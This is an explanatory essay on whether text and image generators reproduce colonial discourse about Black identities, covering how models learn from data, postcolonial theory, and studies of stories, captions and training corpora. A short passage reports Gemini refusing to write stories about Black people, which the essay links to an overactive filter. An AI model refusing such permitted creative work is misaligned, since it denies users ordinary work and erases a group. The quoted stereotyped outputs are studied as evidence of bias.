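# Colonial discourse in generative AI and the representation of Black identities

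## The claim and the systems it concerns

Sabiá-2, a Brazilian language model, wrote a short story about a Black woman named Ana who inherited her strength from ancestors who faced slavery. Meta's Llama 3, given the same request with "white" in place of "Black", wrote about a woman named Emily who quits her office job, studies fine art and starts selling her paintings.

Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025), in *Yet another algorithmic bias*, treat this contrast as typical of generated stories and see a colonial discourse in it. A colonial discourse is a set of statements and habits of description, formed under colonial rule, that presents colonised peoples as inferior, exotic or unchanging and so makes ruling them seem natural. They object that Ana stays what her history made her, while Emily can become someone else. This presents Ana as unchanging, though nothing in her story calls her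 inferior.

Some scholars argue that text and image generators repeat colonial ways of describing people because such descriptions are common in the generators' training data. They also argue that this repetition narrows how people can imagine Black lives.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character, but "next word" is a fair shorthand.

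Developers first gather a very large collection of documents, the training data. A training program takes a stretch of text from the collection, hides what follows, and has the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this process over an enormous number of tokens.

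The size of each adjustment depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave it a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, and a model that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the penalty over the whole collection is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the words "The dog chased" occur 1,000 times in the collection and that "cat" comes next 600 times. The model learns how often people write something, so the best possible prediction for "cat" is 0.6, regardless of how often dogs actually chase cats.

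Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, compare language models with weather models. Meteorologists build their models from measurements of wind and temperature, whereas a language model is a model of a particular body of text. That text is already somebody's description of the world, and any slant in it carries over into the model.

A model has to generalize from similar passages because simple counting would work poorly when most long stretches of text occur once or never. Generalizing also lets it continue a sentence that nobody has written before.

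The training text is also a selection. OpenAI chose to draw 60 percent of the training mixture for its model GPT-3 from filtered web pages and 3 percent from Wikipedia, according to the figures it published in 2020. But the web collection was so much larger that training covered less than half of it and went through Wikipedia more than three times. Rettberg and Wigers note that OpenAI has described the data for later models only vaguely.

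Once training is over, the model generates text by repeating a single operation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through it with a toy vocabulary of three words. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the model gives each possible next word a raw score: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

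$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of word $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature, which is 1 for now. The probabilities are 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "ball" and 0.10 for "car". The program then draws a word at random with these probabilities, so it draws "cat" about two times in three and "car" about one time in ten. It adds the word to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the program draws again.

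A story of a few hundred words is a few hundred such draws, each depending on all the earlier ones, so an early draw can affect much of what follows. If the heroine is named Amara and the second sentence puts her in a fishing village, the rest of the story will probably stay there. The same request therefore produces a different story each time, and any batch of stories that a researcher collects is only a sample of what the model could have produced. Some differences between two batches will be sampling noise, meaning they arise by chance from which outputs happened to be drawn.

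Temperature makes the choices more varied when it is high and more predictable when it is low. The same three scores give these probabilities:

| Temperature | "cat" | "ball" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The paper gives roughly 0.90 for "cat" at the lowest setting, which is a loose rounding. A higher temperature lets rarer words through more often, but the order of the words is the same in every row, and an unlikely word never becomes the most likely one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that the extra variety reduces coherence. In greedy decoding, the opposite extreme, the program always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Ordinary chatbot users often have no access to the temperature setting. Bonil and colleagues collected their stories through public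 chat pages and could neither see nor control it.

### What post-training adds

After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. Given "Write a short story about a Black woman", it might well continue with another homework assignment, because such sentences often appear in lists of assignments. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with preferred ways of answering. In the version that Rettberg and Wigers describe, people grade the model's answers to questions, and developers automate part of this work with fixed sets of questions for which they have already marked some responses as appropriate and others as inappropriate. Further training then makes the kinds of answers that were graded well more likely.

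The assistant still draws one token at a time. Post-training has changed the odds.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as those involving harassment, extremism or hate, and Rettberg and Wigers observe that many novels and films are about these subjects. Companies may add further filters and hidden instructions around the finished model, so what a user sees depends on several layers.

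How far post-training alters what a model learned from its data matters a good deal for the colonial-discourse argument. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence that the usual methods mainly raise the chance of a useful answer at the first attempt, and do not fundamentally extend what the model can reason about. That evidence concerns only reasoning, and it seems quite possible that graders' tastes affect the tone of a story or the kind of heroine who appears in it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international assessment by scientists, developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements.

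### How image generators learn

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Developers collect many of these pairs from the web, where a caption may be only the text that somebody attached to a photograph. In one widespread method, diffusion, the training program adds random visual noise to a picture and has the model estimate that noise, using the caption as a clue. After training on a very large number of pairs, the model can start from noise alone. When a user types a description, the model removes a little of the noise at each step until a picture that fits the description remains. Different starting noise produces a different picture, much as different random draws produce different text in a text generator.

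The model has therefore learned which sorts of picture tend to go with which words in the collection. People took those photographs and wrote the words beside them, often for a purpose such as selling a product or illustrating a news story. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2, critics immediately accused it of reproducing racial stereotypes, as the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* recounts.

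### Where the claim comes from

Julia Barroso da Silveira and Ellen Alves Lima made an early version of the claim in "Racial biases in AIs and Gemini's inability to write narratives about black people", published in the journal *Emerging Media* in 2024. According to Rettberg and Wigers, Barroso da Silveira and Lima discuss how Gemini, the Google chatbot that replaced Bard, refused to generate stories about Black people, and they call this erasure a kind of digital colonialism.

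Erasure is the absence of a group, or of what is specific to it, from outputs where one could expect it. Critics use "digital colonialism", with varying precision, to describe the power that a few technology companies in rich countries hold over other people's data, tools and knowledge. In *Generative artificial intelligence and the risk of technodigital colonialism*, Cambraia and Pyrrho apply a related term, "technodigital colonialism", to the effects of generated text on science, journalism and law. Rettberg and Wigers themselves mention that cases like Gemini's may have a more mundane explanation, an overactive filter against content that might be racist.

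A year later, the complaint had shifted from missing stories to stories that resemble one another too much. The claim's present wording comes from the conclusion of Bonil and colleagues, a team of Brazilian linguists and computer scientists, who write of "a colonial discourse that stifles the imagination of Black identities". *Clustering discourses*, a follow-up by the same group, draws on 2,100 Portuguese stories from a small Llama model and finds a "colonially structured framing" of women's bodies.

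McKenna and Tshuma (2026) have since made the argument from South Africa in *Insidious by Design*, a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot that they call small-scale and exploratory. In their reading, the chatbots define Black characters by what they must overcome and white characters by where they are going. They extend the argument to knowledge, reporting that chatbots asked about development in Africa answered with mainstream development economics and almost entirely left out African theorists. Africa Is Country's *My mother's buried story* (2026) returns to the older term, erasure. It warns that tools built on Eurocentric datasets could erase, on an industrial scale, the histories of Brazilians of African descent, which literature and the media had already pushed aside.

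### The argument in five steps

The argument has five steps, assembled mostly from Bonil and colleagues and from McKenna and Tshuma, though none of these authors sets it out as a numbered chain. A reader can accept some of the steps without the rest. For example, a pattern might be stable but come from the taste of human graders, or it might come directly from the data but not change what readers imagine.

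1. **The training material contains a colonial discourse.** Bonil and colleagues start from the view that the dominant discourses of Western culture are colonial, and that they live on in everyday language long after the end of the empires. McKenna and Tshuma add a point about proportions. Text in English from North America and Europe outweighs nearly everything else in the data, so that a South African name is either missing or reaches the model through what outsiders have written about Africa.

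2. **Models reproduce that discourse.** They generate what is statistically likely. If "Black woman" often occurs near "strength" and "resistance" in the data, a story about a Black woman will tend to head the same way. This requires no intention on anyone's part. For Bonil and colleagues the model handles only an association between words, and it takes a human reader to recognise a history and a relation of power in it.

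3. **The pattern is stable and not chance.** The claim is one of structural bias, meaning a stable, group-dependent difference in what a system tends to produce, which more samples would confirm and not remove. Bonil and colleagues point out that the same plots recur in models from different companies with different training data. McKenna and Tshuma gathered 96 story completions, using several devices and sessions between September 2025 and February 2026, and they too conclude that the outputs are not random.

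4. **The pattern originates in the data.** This goes further than the second step. There the outputs match something in the training material; here the training material is the reason for the match, ahead of the graders, the filters or the wording of the request. Bonil and colleagues describe the ideological marks on the stories as an inheritance from the data. McKenna and Tshuma give a specific case: fathers are often dead or missing in the stories about Black men, and they trace this to decades of official reports and development writing about the breakdown of Black families. They accordingly deny that the system is malfunctioning. In their view it is doing what its makers designed it to do, which is to reproduce the regularities of its data.

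5. **The pattern narrows what people can imagine about Black lives.** Fixed meanings, Bonil and colleagues write, shape "the social imagination of who Black and white women can be". They have no quarrel with ancestry or resilience as themes, and they grant that such stories may be true to the lives of real women. The harm begins, for them, when these become the only positions from which a Black woman ever appears. McKenna and Tshuma think that the quality of the prose makes matters worse: the stories are fluent and even compassionate, so most readers will see nothing in them to object to.

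## What a colonial discourse is and how to recognise one

Whether the training data contain a colonial discourse depends on what the term covers, and scholars use it for much more than insults. One example is the catalogue of the university library in Frankfurt am Main, which holds more than 50,000 photographs that the German Colonial Society and its successors collected between 1887 and 1943. Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues (2026) report in *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* that 22.0 percent of the records marked European name a person, compared with 3.5 percent of those marked African. Most of those 3.5 percent name a titled ruler or give a description in place of a name, such as "2 plantation workers" or "chief's daughter of Ovamboland".

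Some of the records may also contain racist language, but this difference can arise without it. The librarians mostly described what they could see because they had no resources to find out who the people were.

### Discourse

The technical sense of "discourse", as opposed to the ordinary sense of a speech or discussion, comes largely from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The Archæology of Knowledge*, Foucault (1969) observes that grammar permits an unlimited number of sentences, while people have only ever spoken or written a finite number, and he asks "how is it that one particular statement appeared rather than another?" To take an invented example, a cataloguer in Frankfurt could have written, in correct German, that the chief's daughter was called Maria and disliked being photographed, but very few of the African records include even the person's name.

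Foucault studies how statements relate to other statements and to economic and political events, rather than what the writer had in mind. He points out that such relations can hold between writers who have never heard of each other. *Discourse on Language* (Foucault, 1972) argues that every society also controls who may speak, leaving some subjects open to anyone and restricting others to people who meet certain conditions.

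Foucault calls a group of statements with regularities of this kind a "discursive formation". The statements need not agree with each other. SparkNotes' study guide *Part II* mentions economics, where writers can share a set of concepts and still hold different theories of value. Two colonial officials could likewise disagree over whether a people would be fit for self-government in ten years or in a hundred, while both assumed that the people were behind and that officials should judge how far.

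Michel Pêcheux, a French philosopher who worked among linguists, gave the term "discursive formation" a more political meaning. In *Language, Semantics and Ideology*, first published in French in 1975, he defined it as whatever determines what people can and should say from a given position in a society's conflicts. Words take their meaning from such positions, so "civilised" means something different in a governor's report than in an anti-colonial pamphlet. His early work came out in Portuguese in Brazil in 1990, five years before it came out in English, and this kind of discourse analysis has a large following among Brazilian linguists.

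A discourse in this sense is a set of regularities in what people say about a subject, who gets to say it, and whom they say it about. These definitions use the word "can" loosely, and it does not imply a prohibition. For example, nobody forbade the Frankfurt librarians to write down names.

### Said, Bhabha, Fanon and Mudimbe

Foucault wrote little about colonies, but the literary scholar Edward Said applied his idea of discourse to them. In *Orientalism*, Said (1978) studied what British, French and later American writers wrote about "the Orient". He gave the term "Orientalism" three connected meanings: an academic field, a habit of thought that divides the world into East and West, and, from roughly the late eighteenth century, an institution for dealing with the Orient by describing, teaching, settling and ruling it. Said illustrates who gets to speak with the case of Kuchuk Hanem, an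 Egyptian courtesan whom the novelist Gustave Flaubert met. Flaubert's account of her became a widely influential model of the Oriental woman, although "she never spoke of herself" in it.

Said admired some of the scholarship and does not treat this writing as a collection of lies. He argues that it is united by "flexible positional superiority", meaning that the European may come as a scientist, missionary, trader or soldier and keeps the upper hand in each role. He also distinguishes writers' stated opinions, which changed a good deal over time, from an almost unconscious assumption beneath them, which did not change, that the Orient was separate, backward and passive.

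Homi Bhabha, another literary theorist, thought that Said had treated colonial discourse too much as something only the colonisers possessed. In "The Other Question" (1983), Bhabha describes the stereotype at its centre as unstable. The stereotype states something that everyone supposedly knows already, yet people anxiously keep repeating it because nothing could ever prove it. It also contradicts itself, as when colonial writing presents the Black man as both a savage and the most dignified of servants, or as both sexually rampant and innocent as a child. *The racial stereotype, colonial discourse, fetishism, and racism* (2005), which builds on Bhabha, describes how the stereotype alternately generates anxiety and contains it, first by exaggerating how different other people are and then by presenting them as a stable object that the speaker knows completely.

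*The Fact of Blackness* (Fanon, 1952) recounts what it is like to be described by a colonial discourse. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, tells of a child who points at him and tells its mother that it is frightened. Among other Black people, he had rarely had to think about being Black. Now he finds that the white man "had woven me out of a thousand details, anecdotes, stories", including ones about cannibals and slave ships, that all existed before he came along. He is suddenly responsible for his body, his race and his ancestors.

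Fanon accepts that he is the grandson of slaves, in exactly the way, he writes, that President Lebrun of France was the grandson of tax-paying peasants. He objects to being seen through his ancestry when presumably nobody saw Lebrun that way. Bonil and colleagues have a similar objection to the story of Ana, who is explained through her ancestors, while Emily's are never mentioned.

The Congolese philosopher V. Y. Mudimbe's notion of the "colonial library" fits training data best. He developed it in *The Invention of Africa* (1988) and later work to describe the accumulated writing of explorers, missionaries, anthropologists and administrators that made Africa an object of European knowledge. African scholars who wanted to contradict this writing also had to use it, because it supplied the categories and sometimes the only written record, so even a refutation of missionaries' claims about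 a people is organised around those claims.

Gavali and colleagues describe a photograph in the Frankfurt archive that shows, on a small scale, how such a library comes to hold less than its makers knew. The photograph survives in three copies. The caption on the print gives the particular village and what the people are doing there. The other two copies are lantern slides made for lectures, and they have only the label of the series, so anyone who learned from them would learn only that general label.

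Mudimbe's idea suggests that even books hostile to colonialism could help pass its categories on to a language model. Testing whether they do requires statistical evidence, which his theory does not provide.

### Neighbouring terms

A colonial discourse can continue without individual prejudice, which is an attitude that a person holds. A kind and conscientious librarian can extend the discourse by copying "chief's daughter" from an old envelope into a database. Prejudice can also occur without a colonial discourse, since a landlord can detest one Ghanaian tenant for reasons that have no colonial history.

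A stereotype is a single claim about a group. It can exist without supporting colonial rule, as the stereotype that Scots are mean with money does. A colonial discourse contains many stereotypes, some of them incompatible, along with habits that are not claims, such as leaving out people's names. It also includes an arrangement in which one side describes the other.

Coloniality is the survival of colonial hierarchies of race and knowledge after colonial rule has ended. Cambraia and Pyrrho note that people often use the word interchangeably with "colonialism", but that it is meant to stress continuity. They draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, for whom the hierarchies also determine who counts as a producer of knowledge and who is only an object of it. Coloniality is therefore a condition of a society. Discourse can carry it, but so can a system that doesn't describe anyone. Cambraia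 and Pyrrho give the example of an algorithm that American health insurers used to choose patients for preventive care. It ranked people by past spending on their treatment, which put white patients first because hospitals had spent more on them.

Data colonialism, a term made popular by the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, means taking data about people's lives as if it were a free raw material. It differs from colonial discourse because it concerns how data is taken, whatever the data contains. A company that scrapes thousands of excellent Nigerian novels without asking or paying has a problem of data colonialism, even if its model writes varied and surprising Nigerian characters and so reproduces no colonial discourse. A company that pays properly for a licensed archive of mission reports avoids that problem, but it still reproduces a colonial discourse if its model writes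 about grateful natives.

### The "human zoo" captions

In *'We can see a savage'*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Midjourney, a commercial image generator that can also describe pictures in words. They used photographs of "human zoos". Organisers in Europe and the United States put colonised people on show in zoos, parks and world's fairs, often in imitation villages, mainly between the 1870s and the 1930s but as late as 1958 in Brussels. Millions of people came to look. The organisers advertised the people on show as savages and had kidnapped some of them.

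In July 2024 the researchers submitted 134 photographs to Midjourney, whose filters rejected 34. Of the remaining 100, 60 showed people from Africa. The researchers generated 20 captions for each photograph and coded words and phrases in them for five kinds of harm. They then generated more captions, up to 80 for a photograph and 3,839 in all, until no new sub-themes appeared. The percentages come from only the first 2,000 captions.

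| Code | Captions (of 2,000) | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 1,090 (54.5%) | Getting a culture wrong, leaving it out, or hiding the violence | The lip plates of Sara Kaba people become "African masks" |
| Essentialism | 832 (41.6%) | Broad labels and stock objects in place of particulars | People from Dahomey wear "loincloths" that are not in the picture |
| Othering | 568 (28.4%) | People as primitive, violent, exotic or mysterious | Kawesqar people in Paris in 1881 become "cavemen" |
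| Infantilisation | 535 (26.8%) | Adults as children, or as simple, happy and in someone's care | Six Congolese aged 18 to 31 become "children", and their kidnapper a "teacher" |
| Dehumanisation | 221 (11.1%) | People as animals, objects or fantastic creatures | Swimmers in Liège become "dogs standing on hind legs inside the pool" |

One caption could receive several codes, and 202 captions received at least three.

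Poor recognition might lead a program to mistake a headdress for a plant in a blurred photograph, but it does not produce the word "savages". Captions also included coconuts, boomerangs and acacia trees that were not in the photographs. Those details must have come from what the model associates with people who look like those pictured, or with the people it takes them to be.

For a photograph taken in Buffalo in 1901, Midjourney's captions were remarkably close to the historical ones, down to "savages" and a "cavemen rite". But 17 of the 100 photographs had a legible original caption in the image itself, and Alenichev and colleagues single out this picture as one where Midjourney appeared to respond to the old text. This result is therefore weaker than it looks, because the closest match may be partly due to the caption in the image.

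The counts deserve less confidence than the examples. The first author did the coding. The others read the captions, helped to refine the categories and agreed on them, but the article gives no figure for how often two people working separately would give a caption the same code. It also acknowledges that judgements about infantilisation and othering are especially subjective.

The categories are also very wide. Erasure, the most frequent code, includes plain mistakes, such as labelling North Africans as Indians or describing their clothes as jeans. The examples of essentialist words include "African" and "king", so a broad label can count as essentialism, while a specific but wrong one, like "Zulu" for the Sara Kaba, counts as erasure. A caption can avoid both codes by naming the people correctly or saying very little, although the article's own example of a minimal caption, "two women walking",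 would be erasure if the women were performing an important cultural practice.

There was no comparison set, so nobody knows how many captions of white circus performers from the same years would have mentioned smiling, a mysterious atmosphere or the wrong nationality. Gavali and colleagues say automatic tools do badly on old photographs of any kind partly because the photographs have decayed and the tools were trained on modern digital pictures. Midjourney's captions also contained phrases such as "in the style of", which people type when they request a picture. Words like "dreamy" may also come from such requests and appear in captions for any old photograph. However, Gavali and colleagues cite research that found that the sentiment of human-written captions varies with the subject's skin colour, and that captioning systems amplify racial disparities in the captions they learn from. A comparison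 set would probably have shown some difference, though its size is unknown.

The captions may reveal little about how Midjourney describes other subjects, mainly because of the photographs used. Showmen built these scenes to look primitive, with huts, fences and costumes, so a caption that repeats the staging is weak evidence of how the same model would describe a Black dentist in her surgery. The researchers also chose pictures that already circulate widely online, to make it more likely that Midjourney had been trained on them, and they chose Midjourney partly because of earlier evidence that it was biased. These choices were sensible for testing whether the model would produce colonial vocabulary at all, which it clearly did, but they are poor for estimating how often it does so.

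The earlier evidence concerns a different subject, global health. Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) recalls an August 2023 commentary on Midjourney's pictures of global health, which showed white saviours, suffering Black and brown patients, and Africa as a place of wildlife. The commentary gave examples but no counts, and the article says only that such images could "conceivably" go back to colonial ones.

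### A flattering description

Suppose a chatbot describes a woman in entirely positive terms: "She is a queen who carries the wisdom of her ancestors."

A colonial discourse, by definition, need not call anyone inferior, so it can be present without any insult. Said argued that Orientalist writers denied the Orient any possibility of development, even when they praised it with phrases like "the wisdom of the East". Later in his essay, Fanon has well-meaning white people tell the Black man that when they are worn out by life in their big buildings, they will turn to him as they turn to their children. Bhabha concluded that critics should spend less effort sorting images into positive and negative ones, and more on examining how an image fixes a person in place.

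Alenichev and colleagues follow this line and include "charming" and "princess" among their examples of harm. That seems too quick a judgement for a single caption, because a discourse is defined partly by what it leaves out, and one caption cannot show that. The compliment is restrictive if the chatbot portrays white women as dentists, swindlers and bored teenagers but Black women only as queens. If it also writes about Black women in those other roles, the queen is one character among many.

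Even then, two questions remain. The first is whether colonial writers used this role. Their books contain many earlier versions of the keeper of ancient wisdom, but books by Black authors may contain them too, which would complicate any verdict. The second is whether the description makes rule over people seem natural, as the end of the definition requires. In 1890 that link was easy to draw, because a people described as outside history supposedly needed governors to bring them into it. Today there is no governor, so a critic who calls the sentence colonial should be able to name the present hierarchy it supports. Critics of generated stories do have a candidate, a ranking of who gets to have a future. That link is weaker than Said's, because he could point to an actual administration.

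### Objections to the theory

Many critics complain that theories of colonial discourse treat "the West" as a single mind. *Orientalism* invites this criticism because, although it dates Orientalism as an institution from the late eighteenth century, it also finds the underlying habit of thought in Aeschylus, Dante, Victor Hugo and Karl Marx.

The sociologist Vivek Chibber made the most sustained attack on postcolonial theory in *Postcolonial Theory and the Specter of Capital* (2013). He criticises the Subaltern Studies group, historians of India who argued that capitalism had failed to remake the colonies in Europe's image, and that theories built for Europe therefore do not fit them. Chibber replies that capitalism needs people to depend on markets but does not need a liberal culture. Even in Europe, capitalists did not create such a culture, and workers had to fight for their rights. He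 concludes that the contrast between a liberal West and a different East rests on a flattering myth about the West, and that it revives the Orientalist picture in which Western people act on their interests and Eastern people act on their traditions. Partha Chatterjee, a member of the group, answered that Chibber had misread its founder, Ranajit Guha, who was criticising what liberal historians claimed about Europe, not writing Europe's history.

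A study of captions doesn't need to settle that dispute, which is about how to explain whole societies. Another of Chibber's essays, *Orientalism and Its Afterlives* (2020), is more relevant. Chibber finds two incompatible arguments in Said. One is that colonial rule came first and produced descriptions that justified it. The other is that the descriptions had existed since antiquity and helped to cause colonial rule. Under the first argument, colonial discourse is limited, with a beginning and a purpose. Under the second, it is nearly the same as Western culture, so finding it in a large collection of Western text is unsurprising. Bonil and colleagues start from a position closer to the second.

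Said himself feared "too dogmatic a generality" as much as he feared getting lost in detail, and in *Orientalism Reconsidered*, Said (1985) refused the labels "Orient" and "Occident" altogether. He was less receptive to the charge that he had ignored history, which he called weightier in assertion than in proof. Bhabha's emphasis on contradiction is another reply to the worry about overgeneralising, since a discourse that keeps contradicting itself is hardly uniform. The worry remains a practical one for generative models. English-language training data probably contain Fanon, Said and many attacks on empire as well as mission reports, and Alenichev and colleagues accept that training sets include critical scholarship. Anyone who says that a model repeats "the" colonial discourse therefore has to explain why that strand predominates in its output.

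A more serious objection is that a critic who uses all of the theory's concepts together can find colonial discourse in any text. Insults and praise both count as evidence. Leaving people out is read as erasure, and including them under a broad label is read as essentialism. Recurring stereotypes are read as anxious repetition, and contradictions between texts as ambivalence.

The best reply comes from Foucault, who asked the analyst to show which other statements a discourse excludes. A claim about what is excluded can be tested. For example, if a model's stories about Black women exclude ordinary ambition, a few hundred of them should contain hardly any ambitious accountants. If such characters are common, the claim is wrong. Much published criticism does not put its claims to this kind of test, including the caption study, which looked for five harms and had no category for a caption that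 was fine.

The literary scholar Figueira complains that critics of colonial discourse treat academic criticism as if it were political action, and mostly practise it far from the places they write about. Alenichev and colleagues partly concede this. They describe themselves as mostly white academics based in the West, and write that their own article has put the people in the photographs on display again.

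### What would count against the label

Several findings would weaken the case for calling an output colonial. Most of them require looking at more than one output.

- Other groups get the same description about as often. If white heroines also draw their strength from their ancestors, the theme belongs to the genre.
- The people described have names, particular places and trades, and something to say for themselves, and they differ from one story or caption to the next. The Frankfurt catalogue fails on names alone.
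- Nothing like the description appears in colonial writing, or its history clearly runs through somewhere else, such as recent advertising or the group's own literature.
- The mistakes are general. A captioner that puts berets on Frenchmen and confuses Danes with Dutchmen has a problem with stock images and nationalities everywhere.
- The output attributes the colonial words to somebody. "Organisers advertised these people as savages" contains the word, and it is an accurate caption for most of the photographs that Alenichev and colleagues used.
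- The user asked for it. A request for a story about a woman whose ancestors were slaves will produce ancestors who were slaves, whatever the training data contain.

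## How word statistics can carry a discourse

### Who writes the training text

*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) traces how colonial history affected who could write and put online the descriptions that enter a model's training data. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that produces language models.) Internet companies first served the languages of the users they already had, so people whose languages use non-Latin scripts often had to spell them in Roman letters. According to a UNESCO report the paper cites, Google supported thirty European languages and one African language in 2012.

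Access has spread since then, and by 2023 about 80 percent of internet users lived outside Europe and the states that British settlers founded. But the older pages are still online, so developers who collect everything also collect the old imbalance. For languages with little digital text, scripture is often a major source, and it has ties to colonial missions.

Web text also names some groups more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and matched the names in them to a database of people. An average sample contained 85,276 mentions of Western men, 22,185 of Western women, 15,272 of "post-colonial" men and 5,292 of post-colonial women. The "post-colonial" category includes African Americans. Post-colonial women accounted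 for about 4 percent of the mentions. The method only recognises people with a Wikipedia page, and Wikipedia has a similar skew, so part of the imbalance may come from the method itself. It also misses people whom a text describes but doesn't name.

There can also be a great deal of text about a group but almost none in its own language. Held and colleagues give the example of African American English. Enslaved Africans in America had to give up their languages for English, and they carried patterns of West African grammar and pronunciation into it. Slaveholders barred them from writing, and a centuries-long oral tradition followed. Schools, publishers and the media later excluded the dialect. Computers had very little text in it to learn from until researchers began collecting social media posts, usually without asking the writers.

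Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open training collections for the dialect, using a program that estimates how likely a document is to contain it. They found it in 0.18 percent of documents in one collection, 0.007 percent in another, and 0.0009 percent in one that developers had filtered for educational value.

Much of the text that the program identified as African American English was not in the dialect. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample from C4, a widely used collection, and found no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts. Among the texts that the program rated most likely to be in the dialect, 77 percent had none. Many were lists of search terms or the names of rappers such as Lil Wayne. Of the texts that did contain features of the dialect, the readers thought 51 percent were unlikely to have been written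 by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have been written by a person, and some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell something. Deas and colleagues also report that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because the readers agreed on the question no more often than chance would predict.

Developers use filters to discard pages that seem toxic or badly written, which makes the shortage of African American English worse. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans. The supply of text probably matters more than the filters, however. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations in the dialect than tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

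Filters can also remove writing about racism. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a list of hate-speech terms whose most frequent matches on the web included "slave" and "blacks", which occur in histories of abolition as well as on racist forums. Overall, the list removed less than 1 percent of the mentions of people.

Black authors can still be present, because many Black Americans do not speak the dialect and Black writers have published a great deal in standard English. The missing material is mostly everyday talk, in which Black people discuss work, food or their neighbours and have no reason to explain themselves to outsiders.

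### From counts to probabilities

If certain descriptions keep recurring beside a group's name, they raise a conditional probability:

$$P(w \mid g) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(g, w)}{\mathrm{count}(g)}$$

Here $g$ is a phrase that names a group, $w$ is a word or theme that may occur with it, and the vertical bar means "given". The top number, $\mathrm{count}(g,w)$, is how many passages contain both $g$ and $w$, and the bottom number, $\mathrm{count}(g)$, is how many contain $g$.

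In an invented collection of 1,000 stories about "a Black woman", she overcomes hardship with the strength of her ancestors in 600, starts a business in 250, and solves a murder in 150. The conditional probabilities of the three plots, given that phrase, are 60, 25 and 15 percent.

These figures do not yet show that the first plot has anything to do with Black women, because it might be just as common in all the other stories. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for that:

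$$\mathrm{PMI}(g, w) = \log \frac{P(g, w)}{P(g)\,P(w)} = \log \frac{P(w \mid g)}{P(w)}$$

$P(g,w)$ is the share of all passages that contain both $g$ and $w$, while $P(g)$ and $P(w)$ are the shares that contain each one. Multiplying $P(g)$ by $P(w)$ gives the share that would contain both if they were unrelated, in which case PMI is zero. If 20 percent of stories in the invented collection have the ancestral plot, its PMI with "a Black woman" is $\log(0.60/0.20)$, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If 60 percent have it, the PMI is zero because the plot is as common in the whole collection as in the stories with that phrase.

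*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) uses PMI to compare two groups, $a$ and $b$. Subtracting one PMI from the other removes $P(w)$ and leaves a ratio that is easy to interpret:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, w) - \mathrm{PMI}(b, w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid a)}{P(w \mid b)}$$

If the ancestral plot follows "a white woman" 10 percent of the time and "a Black woman" 60 percent of the time, it is six times as likely after "a Black woman". The difference in log probability is $\log 6$, or about 1.8.

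PMI exaggerates the associations of rare words, since a word that occurs only once in a collection gets a very high score with any word next to it. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) therefore looked only at words that occurred at least three times with a term for race, gender or age. Words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity in sentences written by GPT-4 and two other models, as they were in sentences written by people.

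Even when a word has a high PMI with a group, a model may be unlikely to write it. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing. They collected 300 completions per culture for each topic and searched the training data for the foods and clothes that came up. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more of its foods the model had learned, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

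Most of the answers were nevertheless things like chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Items that appeared for more than half of the cultures made up 79 percent of the food answers and 91 percent of the clothing answers. Almost all of these generic clothes were at least a thousand times as frequent in the data as clothes tied to one culture, and the model gave them in place of other items it had learned. Clothes that the data tied to the neighbour's own culture made up less than 1 percent of the answers on average.

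This fits poorly with the colonial-discourse argument, because high frequency here made the answers bland rather than exotic. A critic could call the result erasure, though many of these neighbours presumably do wear jeans. A stereotype appears by default only if its link with the group's name is strong enough to outweigh the generic alternatives.

### How closely models follow the counts

Because models generalise, their probabilities need not match a simple table of word pairs. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the verb tenses that OLMo 2, a later model in the same family, predicts for a given year with predictions based only on word counts in its training data. The model's predictions were closer to the count-based ones than random baselines were. Simple counts may explain less as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding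 in Language Models* (2025) examines a small transformer in which co-occurrence accounted for early gains in linking words to their surroundings, but later gains depended on richer features.

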